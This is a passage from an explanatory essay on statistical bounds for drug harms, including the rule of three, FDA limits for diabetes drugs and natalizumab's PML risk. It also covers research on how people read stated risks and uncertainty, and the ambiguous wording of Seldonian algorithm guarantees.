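When these conditions hold, the bound on injectors is also more useful to an individual than most bounds on drugs. If the factory's units are alike as far as anyone can tell, a patient has no reason to think their injector is riskier than the others, so the failure rate of all injectors is also the best estimate for theirs. By contrast, a person wearing a glucose sensor can compare it with finger-prick tests and learn that it is often wrong for them, and the manufacturer's overall figure is then no longer the best estimate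 for their sensor.

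## Harms too rare for the trials to see

An engineer who needs 299 injector tests without a failure can order 299 injectors, but a drug company has only the patients who joined its trials. Its statisticians therefore calculate how common a harm could be even though no trial patient suffered it. For most new drugs, such a harm could still injure thousands of people once the drug is on sale. Regulators approve the drugs anyway and rely on what they can learn and do afterwards.

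### The rule of three

Suppose that none of *n* patients suffers a harm. By the engineers' zero-failure formula, the 95% upper bound *p* on the share of people harmed satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If none of the n patients in a trial has a particular harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the harm's rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is 1% after 300 patients without a case and 0.1% after 3,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 would be 4.6.

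*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review for drug safety specialists, points out that the rule also works for part of a trial. If 150 of 1,500 patients are over 75 and nobody in the trial suffers the harm, the upper bound on its rate is 0.2% for patients in general but 2% for those over 75. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising medical studies, advises readers to also ask how thoroughly and for how long the investigators looked for the harm.

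The rule is much less useful for a harm that people also suffer without the drug. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who inhaled this painkiller. If none had liver trouble, the investigators could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in a group like this even without the drug, so they also followed patients who had not taken it.

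### What 1,500 patients can show

Regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan agreed on a common standard for testing drugs that people take for months or years for diseases that are not life-threatening. They did so through the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Under ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995), a company should expect to test such a drug on about 1,500 people in all. Usually 300 to 600 of them should take it for six months, and at least 100 for a year. The European Medicines Agency still lists the guideline as in effect.

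The regulators applied the rule of three without naming it. They reasoned that if none of the 100 patients has a serious reaction in a year, there is "reasonable assurance" that the true one-year rate is at most 3%. For the whole group of 1,500, the bound is 0.2%, or 1 in 500, but many of those patients take the drug only briefly. The table shows how often a trial of 1,500 people would miss a harm completely.

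| True rate of the harm | Chance of no case among 1,500 patients | Cases if a million people take the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 5% | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 74% | 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 86% | 100 |

Under the ICH guideline, regulators expect companies to measure short-term reactions well if they affect about 1% of patients within three months, but they don't expect companies to characterise harms rarer than 1 in 1,000. They want more patients if animal tests or similar drugs have given cause for concern, or if the drug's benefit is small. When regulators wrote the guideline, Japan accepted as few as 500 patients before approval because it required companies to monitor a drug after launch.

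Harms that also have other causes, like the extra seizures in the earlier example of an epilepsy generic, are even harder to detect. If a drug raised the yearly rate of heart attacks from 1% to 1.2%, the expected number among 1,500 patients would rise from 15 to 18 a year. A trial would need about 43,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

### Heart attacks and diabetes drugs

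The FDA faced this problem with drugs for type 2 diabetes. It approved them because they lowered blood sugar, which it expected to reduce damage to small blood vessels. But cardiovascular disease is the leading cause of death in people with diabetes, and the trials contained little information about it. Then researchers published an analysis suggesting that rosiglitazone, a widely prescribed diabetes drug, increased the risk of heart attack. Krentz and Hompesch, in *Cardiovascular Safety of New Drugs for Diabetes*, describe this controversy as the main reason the FDA changed its requirements. (The FDA restricted rosiglitazone in 2010, then lifted the restrictions from 2013 after a re-examination of a large trial did not confirm the extra heart attacks.)

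In December 2008, the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) set numerical limits on the risk ratio, which is the rate of events such as heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths on the new drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for this ratio was below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug but would generally require a further trial to show that it was below 1.3.

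The FDA also told companies to include older and sicker patients, who have more cardiovascular events and are likely to take the drug if it reaches the market. Independent experts had to decide what counted as an event without knowing which treatment the patient had received.

An upper limit of 1.8 means that the company had to rule out an 80% increase in risk, but not a smaller increase. It doesn't mean that the FDA would accept an 80% increase. If 2% of patients have an event each year without the drug, a ratio of 1.8 adds 16 events per 1,000 patients per year, and a ratio of 1.3 adds 6. A drug whose true ratio was exactly at either limit would pass the test for that limit only about 2.5% of the time.

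How much apparent harm a company could get past these limits depends on the number of events. If *E* events occur in a trial with two equal groups, and the groups have similar numbers of them, then approximately

upper limit = estimated ratio × exp(3.92/√*E*).

If a drug has no effect on cardiovascular risk, a company needs 122 events for a 90% chance of meeting the 1.8 limit and 611 for the same chance of meeting the 1.3 limit. With 122 events, the multiplier is about 1.43, so a drug could meet the 1.8 limit with an estimated risk increase of up to 26%. With 611, the multiplier is 1.17, so a drug could meet the 1.3 limit with an estimated increase of up to 11%.

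A company could meet the FDA's numerical limit and still fail. The agency warned that an estimated ratio of 1.5 "would not be reassuring" even if the upper end of its confidence interval was below 1.8. The lower end would then be above 1.25, so the trial would have provided strong evidence that the drug was harmful.

The limits also applied to an average across patients. If all patients start with the same risk, a drug that doubles cardiovascular risk in one patient in ten and has no effect on the rest would have a ratio of 1.1 for the whole group. In a trial with 611 events, this drug would meet the 1.3 limit slightly more than half the time.

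### What the trials found, and what replaced the limits

These trials were far larger than the ICH minimum. If 2% of patients have an event each year, a company needs about 30,000 patient-years to collect 611 events, for example by following 10,000 patients for three years. Meeting the 1.8 limit takes only a fifth as many events, so the FDA's two steps let companies sell a drug that had met only this looser limit while they gathered most of the evidence.

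By October 2018 companies had completed outcome trials for eight drugs, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Panel Will Reckon With Need For Diabetes Drug CV Risk* (2018). The FDA later said that none of the trials had found an increased risk of ischaemic events (those caused by a blocked blood supply, such as most heart attacks). That statement did not cover heart failure, and one trial had found more hospital admissions for it among patients taking saxagliptin.

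Some trials found that the drug being tested reduced cardiovascular risk, which led the FDA to approve empagliflozin (Jardiance) and liraglutide (Victoza) for a new use, reducing cardiovascular deaths or other events in certain patients with type 2 diabetes. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported these approvals when the FDA changed its policy. Companies might have found these benefits later, or not at all, if the FDA had asked only for evidence about blood sugar.

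Eight trials without a harmful drug don't show that harmful drugs are rare. Even if the drugs tested were a random sample of new diabetes drugs and the trials never missed a harmful one, the 95% upper bound on the share of harmful drugs would be 31%. The record also can't show how many risky drugs companies abandoned because they expected them to fail.

In 2018 the FDA asked outside experts whether it should keep the limits. They wanted enough safety data before approval, including data on problems such as heart failure, but thought that trials after approval should depend on the warning signs for each drug. In March 2020 the agency withdrew the 2008 guidance and published a new draft, the FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). Instead of setting a limit on the risk ratio, it asks for a minimum amount of experience with the drug:

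- at least 4,000 patient-years in the final phase of trials;
- at least 1,500 patients treated for a year, and 500 for two years;
- at least 500 patients with moderate or severe kidney disease, 600 with cardiovascular disease and 600 over 65, with some patients counting towards more than one group.

This is much more than the ICH minimum. If none of 1,500 patients has a certain reaction in a year, the upper bound on its rate is 0.2%, compared with 3% for 100 patients. But for cardiovascular events, the requirement is looser than the one it replaced. With an event rate of 2% a year and a comparison group of the same size, 4,000 patient-years of treatment would produce about 160 events across both groups. With that many events, a company whose drug had no effect on cardiovascular risk could usually rule out a risk ratio of 1.8 but not 1.3. The FDA can still ask for more events if it has a specific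 concern.

The change was reasonable for drugs that resemble those already tested. It is riskier for a drug that works in a new way, because the eight drugs' record is less relevant to it, and a warning sign in a smaller trial may be hard to distinguish from chance.

### Natalizumab: two cases and a suspension

Natalizumab (Tysabri) treats multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord. The drug prevents immune cells from entering the brain. The FDA approved it in November 2004 after an expedited review, which NEJM Clinician attributes to highly positive one-year results from two trials.

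Within weeks, the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, reported cases of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML) to the FDA. PML is a brain infection, caused by the JC virus, that usually kills or severely disables the patient. About half of people with multiple sclerosis carry the virus, usually without symptoms. According to a presentation by Katz, of the FDA's neurology division, nobody had seen a case in patients on natalizumab before the drug went on sale.

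Two patients with multiple sclerosis had PML, and one had died. Both had taken natalizumab together with another drug, interferon beta-1a, for more than two years in a long-term trial. The company suspended sales in February 2005. A search of the trial records then found a third case, which was fatal, in a patient with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder.

Two cases were enough to raise concern because PML is extremely rare in people with normal immune systems. Two extra heart attacks would have gone unnoticed. The FDA said at the time that the cases did not prove natalizumab was the cause, but it worried that other patients might have the infection at an early stage.

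About 5,000 patients had received the drug from their own doctors, and FDA officials knew of no cases among them. By the rule of three, this gives an upper bound on the risk of 0.6 per 1,000. But the drug had been on sale for only about three months, so the bound applied only to about that length of treatment. The patients with multiple sclerosis who fell ill had taken it for more than two years.

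Doctors then examined patients from the trials and found no further cases. Three cases among roughly 3,000 people gave a rate of about 1 per 1,000 over an average of 18 months of treatment, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000. The risk of longer treatment was unknown.

### The return under restrictions

In June 2006 the FDA allowed natalizumab back on the market. FDAnews (2006) reported that an official called this a "rare" decision and acknowledged that more patients would die. The FDA restricted the drug to patients with relapsing multiple sclerosis who had not responded to other treatments or could not tolerate them. They also had to take it without other drugs that affect the immune system, since such drugs might have contributed to the first cases.

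Patients could get Tysabri only through the TOUCH programme. Doctors had to register, enrol each patient, explain the risks and check the patient after three months, six months and every six months from then on. The FDA's *TYSABRI® Risk Minimization Action Plan* lists both measuring and reducing the risk of PML among the programme's aims. The restrictions therefore gave the FDA a record of who took the drug and for how long, which it needed to calculate rates.

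The only obvious difference between the first two patients with PML and most other patients was that they had taken natalizumab with another drug, but three cases were too few to show whether this mattered. In 2008 doctors found PML in patients taking natalizumab alone, so not combining it with other drugs had not removed the danger.

### From one average to many

By January 2012, there were 201 cases of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML) among about 96,600 patients treated with natalizumab, or 2.1 per 1,000. The FDA had by then identified two risk factors: more than two years of treatment, and earlier treatment with drugs that suppress the immune system. The FDA's *New risk factor for Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) associated with Tysabri (natalizumab)* (2012) added a third, a positive blood test for antibodies to the JC virus.

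Robert Fox, a neurologist, told Practical Neurology (2012) that natalizumab is "a different drug for different patients". *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy* (Bloomgren, Richman and colleagues, 2012) put the rate of the disease at about 11 per 1,000 for patients with all three risk factors who had taken the drug for 25 to 48 months. For patients without the antibodies, it was 0.09 per 1,000 or less. The highest rate was more than 120 times the lowest, so the average of 2.1 per 1,000 was a poor guide to the risk in either group.

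The figure for the lowest-risk group was less certain than it looks. All 54 PML patients with blood samples from before their diagnosis had antibodies. If one had lacked them, the rate among the 45% of patients without antibodies would have been about 2.1 × (1/54)/0.45, or 0.09 per 1,000. But a result of 54 out of 54 is compatible with up to about 5.4% of cases occurring in people without antibodies, which would make their rate 0.25 per 1,000, still far below the average.

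Doctors can now divide patients further by their antibody index, which measures how strongly their blood reacts in the test. The yearly rates below, from Biogen's *Physician Information and Management Guidelines for Patients With Multiple Sclerosis Receiving TYSABRI* (2025), apply to patients with antibodies. The estimate for patients without them is 0.1 per 1,000.

| Cases of PML per 1,000 patients | Index up to 0.9 | Index 0.9 to 1.5 | Index above 1.5 | Earlier immunosuppressants, any index |
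|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Third year | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 | 4 |
| Sixth year | 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 6 |

The first three columns are for patients who had never taken immunosuppressants. In their sixth year of treatment, their average risk is 6 per 1,000, but the risk ranges from 0.6 to 10 per 1,000. Over six years, the yearly risks add up to about 29 per 1,000 (1 in 35) for a patient with a high index and about 2 per 1,000 for a patient with a low index.

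Patients can base treatment decisions on this breakdown, which they could not do with the average. Someone with a high index might take the drug for two years and then switch to another, while someone without antibodies might continue. But doctors have to repeat the test, because 3 to 8% of patients without antibodies develop them in a typical year, and the test misses about 3% of people who have them.

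The narrower figures also depend on which records the analysts used. A doctor could quote either of two official estimates for patients with antibodies and no earlier immunosuppressant use. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the US label, gives 4 per 1,000 for the fifth and sixth years together, while Biogen's yearly figures add up to about 11. The label's estimate is based on cases reported among some 100,000 American patients. Biogen's estimates come from 21,696 participants in four studies and account for people who stopped treatment.

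Finding the risk factors did not bring down the overall rate. By September 2019, about 4.1 of every 1,000 people who had ever taken natalizumab had developed PML, nearly twice the figure in early 2012. Much of the rise probably came from patients staying on the drug longer. The rate levelled off in 2016, perhaps partly because doctors had begun to use the tests.

Records from TOUCH also suggest that less frequent doses reduce the risk. Among American patients with antibodies, those who had moved to a dose about every six weeks had a 94% lower risk of PML than those who stayed on the standard four-week schedule. The patients were not randomly assigned to these schedules, and most of those on the longer one had started on the standard one, so the true difference may be smaller. Biogen also warns that it is not known whether the longer interval controls multiple sclerosis as well as the standard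 one does.

### How often problems appear after approval

Natalizumab's history is unusual, but new safety problems are common after approval. The FDA approved 222 novel drugs from 2001 to 2010, and Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all of them until February 2017. HealthDay (2017) reported that 71 of them (32%) had at least one "postmarket safety event". The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, according to Medical Xpress (2017).

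The researchers counted 123 events: 3 withdrawals for safety reasons, 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind of warning on an American drug label) and 59 FDA safety communications to the public. In most cases the FDA learned something serious about a drug and judged that its benefits still outweighed its risks, so the count doesn't mean that a third of new drugs turn out to be unsafe.

The figure also doesn't measure how many patients were harmed. A warning might follow a few deaths or thousands of injuries, and a drug with no event might be safe, rarely used or poorly monitored.

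*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* gives a more recent count. Of 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020, 36 (69%) had a safety action after approval, but this count includes any new entry in the label's warnings and precautions. Only 6 drugs had new boxed warnings, 4 had safety communications and 2 left the market for safety reasons. By Downing's definition, which covers only these three kinds of action, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) had a safety problem, so the newer count is no evidence that such problems have become more common.

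All 52 drugs received accelerated approval, which the FDA grants to promising drugs for serious diseases on early evidence. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* cites studies suggesting that drugs approved faster have more safety events later. This could be because their trials were shorter or smaller, or because the patients were sicker.

### Reports without a denominator

Regulators learn about many of these problems from spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and companies send in when they suspect a drug has caused harm. These reports can cover everyone who uses a drug, including people too old or ill to join a trial. But regulators cannot calculate a reliable rate of harm from them, because nobody knows what share of cases gets reported.

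When doctors report 40 cases of liver failure among a drug's 200,000 users, the true rate depends on the share of cases they report. It is 0.04% if they report half of all cases, which would mean 80 cases, and 0.4% if they report 1 in 20, which would mean 800. Publicity can also increase the number of reports even if the number of cases stays the same. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators, in their guidance, tell companies not to estimate frequencies from spontaneous reports and to use the rule of three instead.

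The rule of three gives a cautious upper limit on the rate of a reaction that nobody in a trial had, but this limit can be far above the true rate. If nobody in a trial of 1,500 people had a reaction that later affected 1 user in 50,000, the rule would give an upper limit of 1 in 500. A patient who mistook that limit for an estimate would think the reaction was a hundred times more common than it is.

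Spontaneous reports work best for harms like PML, which are so unusual that a doctor who sees one will look for a cause, and they work badly for common harms. If a diabetes drug raised the number of heart attacks from 20 to 24 per 1,000 patients each year, a doctor with 50 such patients would see, on average, one extra case every five years and would have no reason to blame the drug. The FDA therefore needed randomised trials to answer the question about diabetes drugs, however many reports it received.

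### Approval that regulators can revise

These arrangements make approval provisional. The FDA accepts a limited bound on harm before a drug goes on sale, then can require further studies, add warnings, restrict who receives the drug or press the company to withdraw it. Withdrawal is the rarest of these steps, because a dangerous drug may still be the best option for some patients. With natalizumab, the FDA moved from suspension to restricted use, then tailored its advice to different patients as it learned who was at risk.

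Each step requires information and control that regulators do not always have. Someone has to recognise the harm and connect it to the drug, and doctors and pharmacies have to stop supplying the drug when told to. Stopping the drug must also still help the patient. This is only partly true of natalizumab, because PML can appear up to six months after the final dose and no treatment reliably cures it.

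Early detection seems to help. By August 2020 Biogen had recorded 839 confirmed cases of PML. Doctors had found 112 of them before the patient had symptoms, and 92% of those patients survived, compared with 73% of the others. The FDA cautions that they may have survived more often because they had a milder form of the disease, not because they were diagnosed early.

Under this system, most of the harm falls on people who take a drug before regulators discover the danger. Suppose 200,000 people a year start a drug that seriously harms 1 in 2,000 of them. A trial of 1,500 people has a 47% chance of including no case. If the FDA takes 4.2 years to issue its first warning, the drug will already have harmed about 420 people.

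## Telling people about a risk and the confidence behind it

When the FDA learns that a drug on the market is more dangerous than it thought, it often adds a warning, which protects patients only if they and their doctors understand it. Psychologists have studied how people interpret a stated risk and, more recently, how they react when experts admit they are unsure of the number. Much less research covers both at once, although a claim such as "with 95% confidence, at most 1.36% of patients will have a severe reaction" states both a risk and the confidence behind it. The published guarantees for Seldonian algorithms also state both, and their wording makes it easy to mistake the chance that the algorithm has failed for the chance of harm.

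### Thirty per cent of what?

Gigerenzer and Galesic's *Why do single event probabilities confuse patients?* describes a psychiatrist who used to tell patients prescribed fluoxetine, an antidepressant, that they had a 30–50% chance of developing a sexual problem. Many of them thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would report a problem. When he started saying that instead, patients were less anxious about taking the drug.

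The original wording gives a probability for a single event without naming the reference class, so listeners must supply their own. Weather forecasts cause the same problem. Most people in Berlin thought that a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant rain for 30% of the day, and others thought it meant rain in 30% of the region. One woman in New York took it as a measure of agreement among experts, with three meteorologists expecting rain and seven not.

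Gigerenzer and Galesic also asked 190 adults in Berlin what the psychiatrist's phrase meant. Nearly three-quarters of those aged 18 to 35 took it to mean a share of patients, as he had intended, but only about a third of those aged 60 to 77 did. Another third of the older group took it to mean a share of encounters. Within each age group, people with stronger number skills did only slightly better.

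"Three to five of every ten patients" removes the ambiguity by specifying what is being counted. Patients still can't tell from it whether they will be among the three to five, and Gigerenzer and Galesic suggest that optimists find the new wording reassuring because they assume the problems will happen to other people. Some of the relief the psychiatrist saw may therefore have come from this new mistake. His story is also one doctor's experience, and the Berlin survey tested only the ambiguous phrase.

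### Words on the label

The European Union sorts side effects by frequency into five categories, each with a word and a numerical range. The last column of the table comes from *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets*, a survey of 1,003 people in England who saw the word and the number together.

| Word | Patients affected | Readers who thought it likely or very likely to happen to them |
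|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more | 51.9% |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 45% |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 8.1% |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 5.8% |
| Very rare | Under 1 in 10,000 | 4.1% |

At most 1 patient in 10 gets a "common" side effect, so the 45% who expected to get one were wrong, unless they knew something else about their own risk. The answers for "very common" are harder to judge because that category has no upper limit and includes side effects that 8 patients in 10 will have.

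People overestimate the risk of a side effect more when they see only a word for it, such as "common", than when they see a number. Berry, Knapp, Raynor and colleagues did much of the research showing this. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a systematic review, describes four experiments with more than 750 people in all, in which words produced much higher estimates than numbers. In a study of 120 patients taking statins, the mean estimate was 34.2% for the word "common" and 8.1% for the equivalent number. For "rare", the means were 18.0% and 2.1%.

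Giving patients the number brought their estimate for "common" back within its official range of 1% to 10%. But "rare" means 0.1% at most, and patients given the number still overestimated it at least twentyfold on average. A few very high answers might explain that. If 4 patients in 100 answered 50% and the rest answered 0.1%, the mean would be 2.1%. Very high answers are a less plausible explanation for the 18% average among patients given only the word, since about 36 in 100 would have had to answer 50%.

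When people choose the word for a frequency themselves, they often pick one that is too strong. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, 45% of participants called a frequency of 1 in 200 "common", and only 29% chose the official word, "uncommon". Yet when the statin patients were given the word "common", their mean estimate was about 1 in 3. The words don't seem to have a stable numerical meaning, whether people are turning numbers into words or words into numbers.

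People estimate risks somewhat more accurately from exact frequencies than from words or ranges. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study in which 187 people estimated the risk of two out of four side effects more accurately from frequencies than from words, and were also more satisfied with them. Another study, with 134 people, found a similar advantage over numerical ranges for two out of four side effects of tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug. The format made no clear difference for the other side effects in either study.

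### Drug facts boxes

A patient also needs to know how often the harm happens without the drug. Gigerenzer and Galesic quote a warning that children on antidepressants had about a 4% chance of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on a placebo, which is 2 more children in every 100. Ordinary package leaflets usually give only the rate among people taking the drug, so readers can easily blame the drug for every case. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* reports a search of 5,644 citations that found no earlier research on whether readers understand that some cases would happen without the drug.

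Schwartz and Woloshin designed the Drug Facts Box, a one-page table that compares a drug's benefits and harms, in numbers, with those of a placebo or another treatment. In 2009, they and Welch published randomised trials of the box. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, which Woloshin co-wrote, reports that people who received the box understood the drugs better and made more informed choices than people who received standard information. The box for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, shows that the drug's two main trials, taken together, found no meaningful advantage over placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning. It also gives figures for brain swelling and bleeding.

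It is less clear that the table itself helps. *Risk communication in tables versus text* notes that most studies of fact boxes had no comparison group with the same content. In one such study, the comparison group received FDA leaflets that were long and hard to understand and lacked some of the figures in the box. Those readers couldn't learn the missing figures, so the trials are better evidence for including the numbers than for any particular layout. The distinction may not matter much to a regulator deciding whether to replace the leaflets.

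### Admitting uncertainty

Experts often worry that people will trust them less if they admit to being unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this happens in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read short news-style texts about subjects such as unemployment, the number of tigers in India and migration. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a numerical range, or a statement that there was some uncertainty and the true figure could be higher or lower.

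The table shows how each addition changed people's answers, averaged over the four experiments. The changes are in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Compared with the estimate alone | With a numerical range | With a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

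The numerical range slightly reduced trust in the number and did not detectably reduce trust in the source. The sentence saying the number could be "somewhat higher or lower" reduced trust noticeably more, possibly because it leaves readers to guess whether the error is 1% or 50%. Van der Bles and colleagues also ran an experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" found the figure slightly more uncertain than those who saw only 3.9%, but did not trust it detectably less.

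*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a less reassuring study, in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. People may react differently to a forecast of deaths than to an unemployment figure.

Giving an estimate along with the range also seems to help. In the third experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, a range on its own reduced trust in the number, but an estimate followed by a range did not. An upper bound on its own may cause a further problem, because it amounts to a range that starts at zero. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, describes a study by Johnson and Slovic in which people tended to take a lower limit of zero as a sign that the government could be wrong and the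 true risk higher, although the effect was small. For the drug with 30 reactions in 3,000 patients, a company might therefore do better to write "about 10 in 1,000, and probably between 7 and 14" than "at most 14 in 1,000".

These experiments are weaker evidence about whether people understand uncertainty. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, people's sense of how uncertain the number was hardly changed, so they seem to have noticed the range but taken little from its width. The texts also left out the confidence level. They presented a 95% confidence interval for unemployment as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", as though the true figure could not lie outside it. The results suggest that people will tolerate a range, but they don't show how people would react to the words "95% confidence".

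### Ranges around a personal risk

People may react differently when the number is about their own health. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes focus groups that Han and colleagues held with 48 American adults. Most were more worried by a risk of colon cancer "somewhere between 5% and 13%" than by a risk of 9%, though some were less worried or indifferent. In a later experiment, a range in text increased both worry and perceived risk, while a range on a bar graph reduced them. The range replaced the single estimate in that experiment, so the missing estimate may partly explain the worry. A further experiment found no significant difference between text alone and text with a graph.

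Many people given even a single number for their risk don't believe it applies to them. *Effect of interventions including provision of personalised cancer risk information* (Bayne, Fairey and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies that gave people a personal estimate of their cancer risk. More than 80% could recall the number immediately afterwards, but fewer than half believed it was their risk, and those who didn't tended to think theirs was higher. Some may have had good reason to disagree, since such an estimate describes only their reference class.

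*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* advises doctors not to tell patients by default how uncertain their personal risk estimate is. A patient who hears that 30 of 100 similar people will die within five years already doesn't know whether they will be among the 30, and a range around that number is one more thing to explain.

This seems sensible when the range is narrow. A patient deciding whether to take the drug with 30 reactions in 3,000 patients can use 1%, and would rarely decide differently at 1.36%. A regulator has more reason to care, because that difference means 3,600 more reactions among a million users. The uncertainty matters more to the patient when there are few data. In the earlier case of 30 similar patients and no reactions, the upper bound was about 10%, so a doctor who said only that nobody had reacted would leave out something important.

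### Can people keep the two layers apart?

Little research directly addresses how to tell people about both a risk and the confidence behind it. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design decision aids, distinguishes the randomness of future events from the limits of the evidence about them. The first corresponds to the rate of harm in a two-layer claim and the second to the confidence level. The guide describes research on communicating either kind of uncertainty as only just beginning.

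The closest recent test is *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025), which analysed answers from 995 people in two randomised trials, in the United States and Norway. Everyone read a summary of a real study of whether wearing glasses reduces the chance of catching COVID-19. The summaries differed in whether they included a margin of error and in how they described the overall certainty of the evidence, which depends on factors such as possible bias.

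Of the 504 people who saw the margin of error, 73% misunderstood it. The right answer was that glasses may slightly reduce the chance of infection but might slightly increase it. Fewer than 5% chose "Don't know". People who did better on a numeracy test were not clearly better at understanding the margin of error.

The margin of error also seemed to make the message about overall certainty harder to understand. Among Americans who read a plain-language description of that certainty, 37% understood it correctly without the margin of error and 28% with it. In Norway, the figures were 53% and 37%. People who saw both were more likely to conclude that the evidence was "very unsure", when the intended answer was "mixed but more unsure than sure". The statistical evidence for this effect is borderline, and the distinction between those two answers is a matter of judgement. But people seem to have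 combined the two kinds of uncertainty into a general impression of doubt.

Both kinds of uncertainty in those trials concern an average effect, so the trials don't show whether people confuse confidence in an average with the risk to an individual. Other research suggests that they do. Suppose blood pressure falls by an average of 10 points in 900 patients, and the changes have a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 9 to 11. But if the changes follow a bell curve, the middle 95% of patients range from a rise of about 19 points to a fall of about 39, and about a quarter of patients see no fall. A graph of the confidence interval makes the drug look much more dependable than a graph of individual patients' changes does.

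In *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020), people who saw a graph of the uncertainty in a treatment's average effect overestimated the effect and were willing to pay more for the treatment than people who saw a graph of how much individual outcomes varied. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, reports three preregistered experiments in which even experts confused these two kinds of uncertainty. A patient who hears "95% confidence" about an average is therefore likely to expect more certainty about their own outcome than the data support. None of these experiments tested a sentence that gives both a confidence level and a rate of harm, so we don't know how often people would misunderstand one.

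### "Probability of undesirable behavior"

In their 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues write that δ "limits the admissible probability of undesirable behavior". In the insulin example, this behaviour is returning a policy that causes more low blood sugar, on average, than the present one. The phrase doesn't make that clear, and the paper also uses it for an episode of low blood sugar, when it says a user can define the harm by giving a day a score of −1 if "undesirable behavior occurred" in it. But δ limits only the chance of returning a worse policy, not the chance of an episode.

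The UMass introduction for a wider audience has the same problem. It describes a medical researcher labelling records of low blood sugar as undesirable behaviour, and elsewhere says that the probability of undesirable behaviour will stay below the user's chosen limit. In UMass Amherst's press release, *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, Thomas says that a user can specify that "undesirable behavior means dangerously low blood sugar". A reader who puts these statements together will conclude that, with δ at 0.05, the patient has at most a 5% chance of dangerously low blood sugar. Like the psychiatrist's patients, they will then have to decide what the 5% is a share of, and they could easily choose days.

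This reading can be badly wrong. Suppose a patient has low blood sugar on 10% of days. A new policy that reduced this to 9.9% would satisfy the guarantee, but the patient would still have low blood sugar on about 36 days a year. Someone who took the 5% as a share of days would expect no more than 18.

The mistake could also lead a user to choose the wrong setting. To make low blood sugar rarer, they might reduce δ from 0.05 to 0.01. The algorithm would then need stronger evidence before changing anything, so it would leave the patient on the current policy more often. If that policy was bad, the patient could end up with low blood sugar more often. A user who wants to make low blood sugar rarer has to set a stricter limit on the harm itself by changing *g*.

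Thomas and colleagues state the guarantee correctly elsewhere in the paper, as a limit on the chance that the algorithm returns a policy that increases the user's measure of harm. The UMass page is also accurate about diabetes. It says that "with high probability" the algorithm will not change the insulin pump's controller in a way that makes low blood sugar more frequent. The press release omits the probability and describes the algorithm as "guaranteeing that it would not increase the frequency of hypoglycemia". A patient would have no way of knowing that this is a stronger claim than the researchers made.

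Another of their experiments shows how easily readers can confuse a limit with the chance of exceeding it, even when the wording is careful. The researchers used records from 43,303 Brazilian students to predict university grades from entrance exams. To limit unfairness, they wanted the average errors for men and women to differ by no more than 0.05 grade points, and they also set δ, the chance of failing to meet that limit, to 0.05. They wrote that the result held with "approximately 95% probability", which distinguishes the two, but a reader who saw only "0.05" could not tell which they meant.

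### The insulin claim in plain frequencies

A clearer version would say what the harm is, whose days the average covers, what the new policy is compared with, how long the claim lasts and how often the algorithm gets it wrong. The main insulin experiment is hard to describe this way because its measure of harm, based on squared shortfalls, means nothing to most patients. But Thomas and colleagues also ran a version that limited the share of the day with blood sugar at or below 70 mg/dL. Under the starting settings, the simulated patient spent 1.02% of the time there, or about 15 minutes a day. For a real patient with the same figure, the claim might read:

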